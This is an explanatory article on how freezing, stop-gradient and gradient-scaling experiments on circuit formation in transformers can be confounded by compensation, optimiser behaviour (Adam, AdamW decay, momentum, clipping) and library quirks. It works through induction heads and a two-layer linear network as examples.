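# Confounds in freezing and differential-training experiments on how circuits form in neural networks

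## What freezing experiments are meant to show

In a freezing experiment, a researcher studies how a neural network learns by training it once in the ordinary way and once with one part held constant, then comparing the two runs. If the second network acquires some ability later than the first, or never, the researcher concludes that the frozen part mattered for acquiring it. These experiments belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks compute internally, and specifically to the branch that studies how a network's internal mechanisms form during training. Their logic resembles that of lesion studies in biology, and they share some of the same problems.

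### Training, attention and the residual stream

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training begins with random weights and lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. At every step an algorithm computes the gradient of the loss L, which gives for each weight w the rate at which L would change if w rose a little. It then moves each weight a short way downhill:

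w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate. The gradient for one weight depends on the current values of the others, so how each part of a network learns depends on the rest. Freezing a component means leaving its weights out of this update for some or all of training. A component can be a layer, an attention head, a single weight matrix or an embedding (the table of vectors that represent the input symbols).

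Most of the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each position in the sequence. Each layer reads these vectors, computes something from them, and adds the result back in. After layer ℓ the vector at a position is therefore a running sum:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added

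where h(0) is the token's embedding. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it.

Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three different weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another gives a score. The head turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one, averages the values with those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at the query's position. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head takes information from, which depends on the queries and keys,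 is completely separable from what information it takes, which depends on the values and the output matrix. A researcher can therefore interfere with one half of a head and let the other half train.

### Induction heads and the phase change

Take the sequence A 0 B 1 A, and suppose that the network has to predict what comes next. The sensible guess is 0, because 0 followed A the last time. Two attention heads in different layers can produce this guess together:

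1. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, attends from every position to the one just before it. At the second position, which holds 0, it adds the information that the token before was A.
2. A head in the second layer computes a query from the final A. The key that matches is the one at the second position, because that position now carries a trace of A.
3. The second head copies the value it finds there, which stands for 0, to the final position and so raises the probability of 0.

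The second head is an induction head. Its keys must hold information about the preceding token, and in a standard transformer an earlier head has to put that information there, so one layer is not enough. The pair is the standard example of a circuit. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, where the nodes are components or internal features and the edges are the flow of information between them.

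Induction heads interested people who study training because they form suddenly. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, a gauge of how well it used the earlier text. The gain was below 0.15 nats (the unit of the loss) until roughly 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) reproduced the sudden change in a two-layer network small enough to train on a laptop in about seven minutes. Its accuracy first plateaued at 50 per cent, when the network was guessing between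 the two labels present in the sequence, and then rose quickly to 99.99 per cent.

Such a sudden fall in the loss after a plateau is a phase change, and it raises the question of what had been missing until then. Olsson and colleagues add that the question matters for safety, because if useful abilities can form abruptly, undesired ones can too.

### Why watching a run is not enough

The easiest way to study how a circuit forms is to save the weights at intervals and measure something in each saved copy, or checkpoint. For the sequence above, Singh and colleagues take the attention weight from the final A to the correct label, 0, and subtract the weight from the final A to the wrong label, 1. Plotting this difference over training shows the induction head developing.

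Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, did this on a large scale, using the 154 public checkpoints of each model in the Pythia family. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The heads that copy the correct name appeared during or just before the rise in performance, and Tigges and colleagues conclude that they can be "reasonably sure" these heads are responsible for it. They had separate evidence, from interventions on the checkpoints, that performance depended on the heads once they had formed. The timing adds less support than it seems to, because something else could have caused both changes. Olsson and colleagues found the same kind of coincidence in their own data and warn that a "shared latent variable" might explain it. Perhaps the network learns at that moment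 how to make layers work together at all, and induction heads are one of several results.

The tracked quantity does not always show whether the function is present. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) scores heads by how selectively they attend to a given position and uses 30 as the threshold for counting a head as specialised. At an early checkpoint of OLMo 1B, the heads that specialise in the first token scored only 0.6, yet removing them cut accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations relative to matched control heads. At an early checkpoint of Pythia 1B, previous-token heads already scored 74, but removing them did no harm.

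When a circuit forms just as an ability appears, that is also weak evidence that the ability still depends mainly on that circuit at the end of training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that induction heads in Pythia models appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000, just as the models begin to benefit from worked examples in a prompt. Function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task that the examples illustrate, appear only at around step 16,000. The paper concludes that these later heads come to contribute most to learning from examples.

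Researchers can also remove a component from the finished network, which is called ablation. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) argues that intervening at test time can show whether a component is necessary at test time, but not whether it was necessary during learning. A network might need a component only while it learns, just as builders might need a scaffold only during construction.

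Ablation can be misleading even for a fully trained network. Singh and colleagues removed the eight second-layer heads one at a time. Removing the strongest, Head 3, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. Yet the other seven together reached about 98 per cent accuracy without Head 3, as did Head 3 on its own, so the small losses did not show that those seven were idle. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives evidence of backup heads in trained transformers that respond, without further training, when the main heads are removed.

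Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch disrupts singing at once, whereas permanently lesioning it causes a deficit from which the bird recovers. Ablating a component of a trained network resembles the silencing, while freezing one from the first training step is closer to the lesion, because the rest of the network has all of training to adjust.

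Hence the case for intervening while the network learns. Olsson and colleagues did so by altering the architecture. They let each head blend the key at position j with the key at the position before:

k(j) ← s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j−1)

with a trainable s between 0 and 1 for each head. This hands the network the previous-token step for free. One-layer models then acquired the ability they otherwise never developed, and deeper models acquired it earlier. That is much better evidence than a coincidence of two curves, although Olsson and colleagues themselves caution that in large models induction heads may be only part of the story. Singh and colleagues went further and clamped activations, holding chosen steps of the circuit at their ideal values throughout training. Both methods supply a piece of the circuit. Freezing a component at its random initial weights does the reverse and withholds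 one.

### Four questions that one frozen run can seem to answer

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which traces a temporary dip in a language model's performance during training, uses "separate interventions for separate causal questions". Freezing experiments need the same care, because "does this component matter for the circuit?" can mean at least four things:

- Existence: would the circuit fail to form if the component were absent?
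- Learning: would the circuit fail to form if the component were present but its weights never changed?
- Timing: does the component's learning determine when the circuit forms?
- Hosting: in an ordinary run, is the component part of the circuit?

Whether a circuit needs a particular head, whether other heads affect when it forms, and which heads host it in normal training are separate questions, and their answers differ in real networks. Singh and colleagues retrained their small transformer eight times from the same initial weights, each time with a different second-layer head as the only active one in that layer. The network learned the task every time, so no particular head is necessary, but it always learned later than the full network did, so the presence of the other heads affects timing. These results don't show which heads host the circuit when all eight train together. Head 3, the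 fastest learner alone, did become the strongest in the full network, but Head 1, the second to emerge there, was the third slowest alone.

A claim that a component hosts a function also needs to specify when in training it does so. Tigges and colleagues found a head in a small Pythia model that began copying names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, while the model kept doing the task by the same overall method.

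An invented example shows how a single result bears on all four. Suppose a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer trains on sequences like A 0 B 1 A. In the ordinary run, one first-layer head, P, becomes the only previous-token head, and the loss drops at step 10,000. A researcher repeats the run with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order, but freezes P at its random initial weights. The loss then drops at step 14,000 and ends just as low. The researcher inspects the network and finds an induction circuit with another first-layer head in P's place.

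The circuit formed although P learned nothing, so P's learning is not necessary, at least in this network and with P held at these values. The result does not show whether P itself is necessary, because P kept adding its random mixture of earlier tokens to the residual stream throughout training, and the rest of the network may have made some use of that mixture. Testing whether the circuit can form without P would require a run with P deleted.

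A delay of 4,000 steps could occur because the phase change normally has to wait for P, or because a frozen P adds noise to the residual stream and the other heads need time to learn around it. Drop times might also vary by a few thousand steps whenever anything changes, and one pair of runs cannot rule this out.

To find out which head hosts the role, researchers have to examine the ordinary run. In the example, P was the previous-token head in that run. The frozen run can't show this, because P had no chance to take the role there. The equal final loss therefore doesn't mean that P was unimportant in the ordinary run.

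### The inference as a comparison of two runs

In its simplest form, a freezing experiment compares two training runs that share their initial weights, data and settings, and differ only in whether component c learns. If the outcomes differ, researchers conclude that c's learning caused the difference.

The shared settings have to be identical, because the timing of a phase change depends on many things besides the component under study. For instance, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time until an induction head emerges in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length.

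Suppose all of that is in order. The weak word in the argument is then "only". Write r for all the weights outside c. In the ordinary run, step t updates them by

r(t+1) = r(t) − η · ∂L/∂r, evaluated at c(t) and r(t)

and in the frozen run by

r(t+1) = r(t) − η · ∂L/∂r, evaluated at c(0) and r(t)

At the first step, the other weights receive the same update in both runs. From the second step on, their updates differ because c has moved in one run and not in the other, so every weight in the network follows a different path. The measured difference between the runs is a valid causal effect of freezing c. Researchers make a further claim when they treat it as a measure of what c contributes when it learns normally, and that claim could be wrong for three reasons.

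One threat is that other components compensate by learning to do what c would have done, so freezing c has little or no effect even though c ordinarily contributes a lot. Another is that holding c at some value changes the optimisation problem for the remaining weights, which may make it easier or harder for reasons unrelated to c's role in the circuit. A third applies to experiments that slow a component down or compare components trained at the same nominal learning rate. The effective learning rate, meaning how fast a component's function changes per step, also depends on the network's width and on how the function is written in terms of its weights, so components with the same nominal rate may change at different speeds.

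## Four ways to stop one layer from learning

Comparing a frozen run with an ordinary one assumes that freezing a component does nothing except leave its weights out of the update. Researchers implement freezing in at least four ways, which mostly produce the same run under plain gradient descent but not under the optimisers people use to train transformers. With those optimisers, the weights of a supposedly frozen layer can shrink to a third of their original size, and a supposedly slowed layer can learn at nearly full speed.

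### A three-layer example

A residual network with one weight per layer is enough to show the differences. Each layer multiplies its input by its weight and adds the result back in:

h1 = x + w1 · x

h2 = h1 + w2 · h1

h3 = h2 + w3 · h2

The first term in each line is the skip connection, which carries the running sum past the layer unchanged. The loss is L = ½(h3 − y)², where y is the target. With x = 1, w1 = 1, w2 = 0.5, w3 = 1 and y = 4, we get h1 = 2, h2 = 3 and h3 = 6, and the loss is 2.

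A researcher who wants to stop the middle layer can use:

- Weight freezing: leave w2 out of the list of weights that the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates, is allowed to change.
- Stop-gradient: wrap part of the layer in an operation that returns its input unchanged but passes no gradient backwards.
- Gradient scaling: multiply the gradient for w2 by a factor s before the optimiser uses it. Setting s = 0 should stop the layer, and s = 0.1 should slow it.
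- A zero learning rate: compute everything as usual, but set η to 0 for w2.

### What stop-gradient cuts off

Training code computes gradients from the output back towards the input. Here the derivative of the loss with respect to h3 is h3 − y = 2. Layer 3 and its skip connection together multiply h2 by 1 + w3 = 2, so the derivative with respect to h2 is 4. The gradient for w2 is that 4 times the layer's input, h1 = 2, which makes 8. One step further back,

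∂L/∂h1 = 4 · (1 + w2) = 4 + 2 = 6

where the 4 comes through the skip connection and the 2 comes through layer 2. Since x = 1, the gradient for w1 is also 6.

Suppose the researcher puts the stop-gradient on the layer's output, so that h2 = h1 + stop(w2 · h1). The network's predictions stay the same and w2 gets a gradient of 0, as intended. But the stop-gradient also blocks the gradient that flows through layer 2 to layer 1, so the gradient for w1 falls from 6 to 4. If the researcher wraps only the weight, so that h2 = h1 + stop(w2) · h1, then w2 still gets 0 and w1 still gets 6, just as with weight freezing.

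This matters more when the layer contributes more. When w2 is small, the skip connection carries nearly all of the signal. When w2 = −1.5, the correct factor is 1 + w2 = −0.5, but the skip connection alone supplies a factor of 1, so layer 1 would train in the wrong direction.

Skip connections in a transformer are also limited to a single position in the sequence. The earlier sequence A 0 B 1 A shows why this matters in a two-layer, attention-only network whose loss counts only the final prediction. The circuit uses the previous-token head's output at the second position, which the induction head in layer 2 moves to the final position. A stop-gradient on the outputs of all the second-layer heads blocks the only path from the loss back to that output, so the previous-token head gets no gradient for its part in the circuit. A researcher who sees no circuit form might conclude that the second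 layer has to learn, although the stop-gradient also removed the signal that would have trained the first layer to do its part.

Gradient scaling can go wrong in the same place. Multiplying w2's gradient by 0.1 after the backward pass leaves all other gradients unchanged. Some code instead replaces the layer's output z with 0.1 · z + 0.9 · stop(z), which has the same value but passes back only a tenth of the gradient to everything that feeds into z. The gradients are then 0.8 for w2 and 4.2 for w1.

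### Zero gradients under four optimisers

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights by w ← w − η · g, where g is the gradient estimated from a small batch of data at each step. If either g or η is 0, w doesn't change. So under SGD with no extra settings, weight freezing, a stop-gradient on the weights, s = 0 and η = 0 all give the same run.

Most training adds momentum, a running sum of past gradients. In its default form, PyTorch's *SGD*, the optimiser in a widely used library for training networks, computes

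b ← μ · b + g

w ← w − η · b

with μ often set to 0.9. Under a steady gradient, b settles at g / (1 − 0.9) = 10g, so each step moves the weight by 10ηg. Now let the researcher zero the gradient in the middle of the run. The stored sum shrinks by a tenth per step, to 9g, then 8.1g and so on, and these remainders add up to 90g. The weight therefore moves by another 90ηg, or nine steps' worth at its old pace, after its gradient has stopped. About 90 per cent of that happens within 22 steps. In a long run this hardly matters, but it would spoil an experiment that switches a layer on and off every few steps.

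Adam, the optimiser behind most transformer training, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β1 · m + (1 − β1) · g

v ← β2 · v + (1 − β2) · g²

w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. The defaults in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* are β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. If gradients stop mid-run, m decays within a few dozen steps while v hardly changes, so the weight again keeps moving for a total of about nine steps' worth of movement.

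AdamW adds weight decay, a steady pull towards zero that is meant to keep weights small:

w ← w − η · λ · w

This line contains no gradient, so it still shrinks the weights when the gradient is 0. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.1, each step multiplies every weight by 0.9999. After 10,000 steps the weights are at 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent, of their original size. In an ordinary run the gradient counteracts the decay wherever a weight is useful, but the held layer has no gradient to do this.

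The effect on an attention head is larger than the effect on each of its matrices. Attention scores depend on the product of the query and key matrices, so if both shrink to 37 per cent, the scores shrink to about 14 per cent for the same inputs, and the attention weights become more uniform. The head's output depends in the same way on the value and output matrices, so it also falls to about 14 per cent. A researcher who meant to keep the head at its random initial weights has slowly removed it, and so has tested whether the circuit can form without the head instead of whether it can form while the head is prevented from learning.

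The default settings give different results in PyTorch and in Optax, the optimiser library usually used with JAX. PyTorch's default is λ = 0.01, which leaves 90 per cent of the weight after the same 10,000 steps. Optax's default is 0.0001, which leaves 99.9 per cent.

An older form of weight decay adds λ · w to the gradient. Under plain SGD, this shrinks the weights just as gradually. Under Adam, it shrinks a held layer much faster, because the decay term is the layer's only gradient and Adam rescales it to a step of about η. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.02 that the researcher "froze" from the start would reach zero within a few dozen steps.

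Setting the learning rate to zero avoids both the coasting and the decay in current PyTorch and Optax, since both multiply the whole update by η. That is a convention and not a law. Optax notes that the paper that introduced AdamW did not multiply the decay by the base learning rate, so in code that follows the paper a base rate of zero would leave the decay running. Some frameworks also put the rate inside the momentum sum, as PyTorch points out in its SGD code:

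b ← μ · b + η · g

w ← w − b

In that version, a learning rate of zero blocks new gradients, but the stored momentum keeps moving the weights until it decays. In all of these versions, the running averages keep changing while the weights are not moving, which matters if the layer later resumes training.

### Adam nearly cancels gradient scaling

Suppose that a researcher wants to slow a layer tenfold and multiplies its gradients by s = 0.1 from the first step. Under SGD, with or without momentum, this is the same as a tenfold lower learning rate. Under Adam, for the same series of raw gradients, m becomes s times as large and v becomes s² times as large, so √v also becomes s times as large. The update is then

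η · s·m̂ / (s·√v̂ + ε) = η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε/s)

The factor s cancels, except that ε becomes ε/s. For a weight whose gradients are typically about 10⁻⁴, the denominator rises from 0.00010001 to 0.0001001, so a change meant to slow learning tenfold shrinks the step by only about 0.1 per cent.

A researcher might run s = 1, 0.1 and 0.01, find three almost identical learning curves, and conclude that the layer's speed has no influence on when the circuit forms, even though the speed hardly varied between runs. Setting s = 0 then stops the layer completely, apart from coasting and decay. This abrupt change would look like a threshold in the network, but it comes from the optimiser.

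The cancellation fails under some conditions, for example when the gradient is so small that ε dominates the denominator. For gradients around 10⁻⁸, the normal step is half of η, and scaling the gradient by 0.1 reduces the step to 9 per cent of η, which is about 5.5 times smaller. At 10⁻¹⁰, the step shrinks by almost the full factor of ten. Since gradient sizes vary between layers and over training, the same s can slow some weights and leave others unaffected.

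Another is a change of scale mid-run. The average m adjusts within tens of steps, but v takes thousands. If the researcher introduces s = 0.1 after a long stretch of steady training, the layer does slow down at first. By the formulas above, and with constant raw gradients, it moves at 11 per cent of its old speed after 100 steps, 16 per cent after 1,000, 41 per cent after 3,000 and 77 per cent after 5,000. Removing the factor later briefly increases steps to about five times their usual size.

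Scaling also still affects Adam's updates if it applies to only some of the paths by which a gradient reaches a weight. Suppose one path contributes +3 and another −2, for a total of +1. Scaling the first path by 0.1 changes the total to −1.7. Adam mostly ignores the gradient's size but keeps its sign, so the weight now moves at about its normal speed in the opposite direction. The researcher has changed the balance between two influences on the weight rather than slowing its learning.

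The direct way to slow a whole layer under Adam is to lower its learning rate. PyTorch's *torch.optim* (2025) lets users put a layer in its own parameter group with its own learning rate and weight decay. In Optax, users can get the same effect by scaling the updates Adam produces, not the gradients it receives. Even then, lowering the nominal rate tenfold may not lower the effective rate tenfold.

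### Clipping spreads the effect to other layers

Large gradients can throw a run off course, so training code often limits, or clips, their combined size. PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_* treats the gradients of all the weights it is given as one long vector and computes its length, the norm. TensorFlow's *tf.clip_by_global_norm* spells out what happens next. It multiplies every gradient by

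clip limit / max(total norm, clip limit)

Clipping gradients by their total norm makes each layer's step depend on the other layers' gradients. Suppose two layers have gradient norms of 3 and 4 and the limit is 1. The total norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, so clipping divides both gradients by 5 and leaves norms of 0.6 and 0.8. If the researcher freezes the layer with norm 3, the total is 4, and clipping leaves the other layer with a norm of 1. Under SGD, that layer's step grows by 25 per cent, from 0.8 to 1, even though the researcher changed nothing in that layer. Freezing the other layer instead would enlarge the remaining step by 67 per cent.

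With clipping, the other weights' updates can therefore differ between the ordinary and frozen runs from the first step. If the frozen network forms its circuit earlier, the only cause might be a higher effective learning rate for the other weights.

The problem is milder under Adam, because Adam cancels a constant 25 per cent just as it cancels a constant s. Some of the problem remains because clipping affects only some batches, which changes how much each batch counts in Adam's running averages.

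The four interventions also affect clipping differently. Freezing a layer's weights or applying a stop-gradient to them leaves its gradient out of the total norm. A zero learning rate keeps that gradient in the total, so the other layers' first updates match those of the ordinary run. The effect of gradient scaling depends on whether it comes before or after clipping. If the researcher scales the held layer's gradient norm of 3 by 0.1 before clipping, the other layer's clipped norm is 0.997, almost the same as if the held layer were frozen. Scaling after clipping leaves the other layer's norm at 0.8.

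Including the held layer's gradient in the clipping norm and then discarding it is probably the better default. But that gradient may stay large because the layer's weights can't change, and clipping would then slow learning in the other layers. Where training is stable enough, turning clipping off in both runs is simpler.

### Missing gradients and zero gradients

Whether momentum and weight decay keep changing a held layer often depends on whether its gradient is 0 or None, which is how PyTorch stores a gradient that does not exist. According to PyTorch's *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, the optimisers carry out a step when the gradient is 0 and skip the weight when it is None. This function, which clears gradients between steps, now sets them to None by default.

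The usual way to freeze a weight in PyTorch is to switch off its requires_grad flag. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* explains that the backward pass stores gradients only for weights that have the flag on. If gradients are cleared with the default setting, a weight with the flag off has no gradient and the optimiser does not update it. However, the optimiser checks the gradient and not the flag, so a weight with the flag off can still change if it has a gradient. In the forum thread *Does optimizer skip update of parameters with requires_grad=False?*, the user ptrblck demonstrates this with a single weight under Adam at a learning rate of 1. With the flag off, ptrblck sets a gradient by hand and takes a step, which brings the weight to −2.6148. Another step with a gradient of exactly 0 moves it to −3.1908. When the gradient is then set to None, a further step leaves the weight at −3.1908.

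Multiplying a layer's gradients by 0, or clearing them to zeros as older code did, still lets momentum and weight decay change its weights, but leaving the gradients missing does not. The advice in the thread is to pass the optimiser only the weights that are supposed to train, so that this difference no longer matters.

In JAX, stopping a gradient sets it to zero. The JAX documentation gives the example of squaring 3, where the derivative is 6 but becomes 0.0 when the 3 is wrapped in a stop-gradient, while the value stays 9. If the training code passes that zero to AdamW, AdamW still applies weight decay. Optax's freeze function, which sets chosen gradients to zero, also leaves the decay running if it is placed before AdamW, but stops both the gradient and the decay if placed after it. Optax's selective_transform is safer because it runs the optimiser only on the unfrozen weights and sets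 the updates of the others to zero.

Optax's masked function can cause a worse problem. It passes the raw gradients of weights outside the mask through unchanged as their updates, although its name suggests that it freezes those weights. In the discussion *Freezing a subset of the parameters using Flax and optax.masked*, a reply to the user matthias-wright attributes a failed attempt at freezing to this behavior. Because Optax adds updates to the weights, adding a raw gradient moves the supposedly frozen weights in the direction that increases the loss, at a learning rate of 1.

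### Fixed weights do not fix the layer's behaviour

Even a layer whose weights never change can behave differently as training goes on. Some layers contain batch normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the current batch and divides by its standard deviation. PyTorch's *BatchNorm1d* also keeps running estimates of the mean and variance for use at evaluation, and by default replaces 10 per cent of each estimate with every new batch. Switching off requires_grad doesn't stop these updates, because the estimates are not trained weights and are updated whenever the layer is in training mode (PyTorch, *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm*). After 22 batches, about 90 per cent of each estimate comes from data processed since the freeze.

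Putting the layer in evaluation mode stops its estimates from updating, but the layer then normalises by old statistics while the earlier layers keep changing its inputs. The researcher should therefore treat evaluation mode as part of the intervention and report it.

Standard transformers normalise each vector by its own statistics and keep no running estimates, but they usually apply a trainable gain, one multiplier per dimension, just before the attention weight matrices. Scaling a matrix's inputs has the same effect as scaling its columns, so if the gain still trains, it can effectively rescale the columns of the "frozen" query and key matrices.

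A frozen layer's inputs can still change as earlier layers train. In the three-layer example, one SGD step at η = 0.01 takes w1 from 1 to 0.94. That lowers h1 from 2 to 1.94, and layer 2's output falls from 1 to 0.97 although w2 has not moved. In *What Should We Freeze?*, Aguilar (2026) adapted an image classifier to a new task with 70 per cent of its units frozen to preserve its old ability, choosing those units either by the size of their contribution or at random. Choosing by contribution preserved more of the old ability than choosing at random only if Aguilar also cut the connections from trainable units into frozen ones. With the connections left open, it preserved less. These connections are hard to cut in a transformer, because every layer takes its input from the shared residual stream.

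A layer's inputs can change while its weights are frozen. This is acceptable in a study of whether a circuit can form without that layer's weights learning, because the rest of the network should be free to adapt. But the researcher can then claim only that the layer's weights were constant. Holding the layer's output constant requires clamping, as in the experiments of Singh and colleagues.

### Checking that the layer was held

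The basic check is to save the layer's weights and running statistics when the hold begins and compare them with later copies, number by number. The test should run for at least several hundred steps. With the AdamW settings above, one step shrinks a weight by one part in 10,000, which is easy to miss in a plot, but 1,000 steps shrink it by nearly 10 per cent. If the hold starts mid-run, the test has to start there too, with the optimiser's stored averages in place, because those averages are empty at the first step of training and no coasting can show up.

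The researcher should make the same comparison for the layers that are supposed to learn. Many networks train in bf16, a number format with about two to three significant digits, so rounding can erase a small update. For one language model with 1.7 billion weights, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, Aguilar estimates that ordinary bf16 discards typical updates to 35 per cent of the feed-forward weights. A tenfold lower learning rate would make this worse, so a layer that the researcher meant to slow down may have stopped learning.

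Running the first step twice from the same initial weights on the same batch, with and without the hold, shows whether the intervention reached other layers. Before clipping, every other layer's gradient should be identical in both runs. In the three-layer example, a gradient of 4 for w1 where the ordinary run has 6 would mean that a stop-gradient is in the wrong place. Comparing the updates after clipping shows whether the other layers now take larger steps. PyTorch's clipping function returns the total norm, so it can be logged throughout both runs without computing it separately.

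For a slowed layer, the number to record is the ratio of its actual update size to the ordinary run's, with the same gradients and optimiser state in both. If s = 0.1 is meant to slow the layer tenfold but the ratio at the first step is 0.999, Adam has cancelled the slowdown. Finally, feeding the held layer a stored batch of inputs at different points in training distinguishes the two senses of "constant". Its outputs on that batch should stay the same, even though its outputs on real text will change.

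The table lists the expected values in these logs when a hold or slowdown begins mid-run. They apply when weight decay is used only with AdamW, the code follows current PyTorch or Optax conventions, and the layer's own gradients are scaled before clipping.

| Intervention | SGD | SGD with momentum | Adam | AdamW | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights left out of the optimiser, or gradient missing | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | Nothing changes | Larger steps if clipping is active |
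| Stop-gradient on the weights, zeros passed on | Nothing changes | Weights coast for about nine steps' worth | Weights coast for about nine steps' worth | Weights coast, then keep shrinking | Larger steps if clipping is active |
| Stop-gradient on the output, zeros passed on | Nothing changes | Weights coast for about nine steps' worth | Weights coast for about nine steps' worth | Weights coast, then keep shrinking | Earlier layers lose the signal through this layer; clipping changes too |
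| Gradient multiplied by 0.1 | Weights learn at a tenth of the speed | Weights slow to a tenth of the speed over tens of steps | Weights slow at first, then return to nearly full speed | As under Adam, with decay at full strength | Larger steps if clipping is active |
| Learning rate of zero | Nothing changes | Weights stay fixed; stored momentum changes | Weights stay fixed; both averages change | Weights stay fixed; both averages change | Same first step as in the ordinary run |

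## Freezing one factor in a two-layer linear network

Suppose the code works, and the frozen weights stay constant while everything else trains as it should. The comparison with an ordinary run can still mislead, and a network with two weights is enough to show how. The first layer multiplies its input by a and the second multiplies the result by b, so for an input of 1 the output is

f = a · b

The target is 1 and the loss is L = ½(1 − ab)², where a and b are the weights of the two layers. The layers have the same role, since the loss depends only on their product. If a method ranks one layer as more important than the other, the difference must come from something other than the layers' roles.

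The formulas are simplest under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent in which the steps become infinitely small and the step count turns into a continuous time t:

da/dt = b · (1 − ab)

db/dt = a · (1 − ab)

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other weight. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) call this the dynamical feedback principle in *Position*. Both weights therefore change slowly while they are small and faster once they have grown.

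### Three runs with the same final function

Write p for the product ab. By the product rule,

dp/dt = (a² + b²) · (1 − p)

If a and b start equal, they stay equal, so a² + b² = 2p and dp/dt = 2p(1 − p). This is the logistic equation, whose solution is an S-shaped curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/p(0) − 1) · e^(−2t))

When a and b both start at 0.1, their product starts at 0.01. It passes 0.1 at time 1.2, 0.5 at time 2.3 and 0.9 at time 3.4. The loss therefore plateaus, then falls quickly, like a small phase change.

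Now hold b constant. Only a moves, so dp/dt = b²(1 − p), and the solution is an exponential approach to the target:

p(t) = 1 − (1 − p(0)) · e^(−b²t)

This curve is steepest at the beginning and has no plateau. How long learning takes depends on b², and therefore on the value at which the researcher chose to freeze b.

| Run | a and b at the start | Time until ab = 0.5 | a and b at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
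| Both learn | 0.1 and 0.1 | 2.3 | 1 and 1 |
| b held at 1 | 0.1 and 1 | 0.59 | 1 and 1 |
| b held at 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 68 | 10 and 0.1 |

Freezing b at its final value of 1 speeds up learning fourfold, so a researcher might conclude that b's learning hinders the process. Freezing b at its initial value of 0.1 slows learning thirtyfold, which suggests that b's learning drives the process. If the researcher stopped that run at time 5, when the ordinary network has finished, the product would be at 0.06 and the function would seem unable to form. Freezing b at about 0.53 makes the network reach the halfway point at the same time as the ordinary one, so b's learning would appear to make no difference.

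All of these results come from one network, and every run ends with the same function, ab = 1. Setting b to 0 afterwards would destroy that function in each of them. The delay therefore can't measure what b contributes. (The run with b held at 1 does have a head start, because its product begins at 0.1. Starting a at 0.01 removes the head start and only raises the time from 0.59 to 0.68.)

The shape of the curve is no better as a measure, because the plateau disappears in the same way whether a or b is frozen at a nonzero value. The plateau comes from two small factors learning together, so it can't be attributed to either one alone.

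In terms of the four questions from the beginning, b has to exist and be nonzero, but it does not have to learn. The answer to the timing question depends on the value at which b is frozen.

### What ordinary training conserves

Why does a end at 10 in one run and at 1 in the others? Multiply the equation for a by a, and the equation for b by b. The right-hand sides are then identical, so a² and b² grow at the same rate and

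a² − b² = constant

Weights that start equal must therefore end equal, at 1 and 1, although infinitely many other pairs have a product of 1.

If a has learning rate η_a and b has learning rate η_b, the same steps give

a²/η_a − b²/η_b = constant

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, multiply this through by both rates, which keeps the formula meaningful when one rate is zero. With η_b = 0, the formula becomes −η_a · b² = constant, which only means that b is frozen. Freezing b has removed the constraint that kept the two layers in proportion, so a can grow to 10 and supply the whole missing factor.

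Slowing b has a much milder effect than freezing it. With η_a = 1 and η_b = 0.1, a run that starts at a = b = 0.1 reaches the halfway point at time 6.8, about three times as late as the ordinary run, and ends at a = 1.77 and b = 0.57. Slowing a instead of b by the same factor gives exactly the same delay. Kunin and colleagues point out that the two rates affect the dynamics only through their product and through the conserved quantity. When a and b start equal, the delay from slowing one layer therefore can't show which layer matters more.

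Unequal starting values make the two layers look different even though they play the same role. With a = 0.1 and b = 3, the ordinary run reaches ab = 0.5 at time 0.037. Freezing b leaves that time unchanged, because b would only have moved from 3 to 3.02. Freezing a increases it to 34, about 900 times as long. The layers are interchangeable in f = ab, and swapping their starting values would swap these results, so it would be a mistake, though a natural one, to conclude that the first layer is crucial and the second irrelevant.

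The lost constraint also affects training after b is released. If b is held at 0.1 until the product reaches 0.5, a has grown to 5 by the time b starts to learn. From then on, a² − b² stays at about 25. The product climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 in 0.064 units of time, compared with 1.1 in the ordinary run. During the rest of training, b doubles to 0.2 while a barely moves. The weight b learns this fast because a became so large during the freeze, but a researcher could easily take the burst as evidence that the function had needed b to learn all along.

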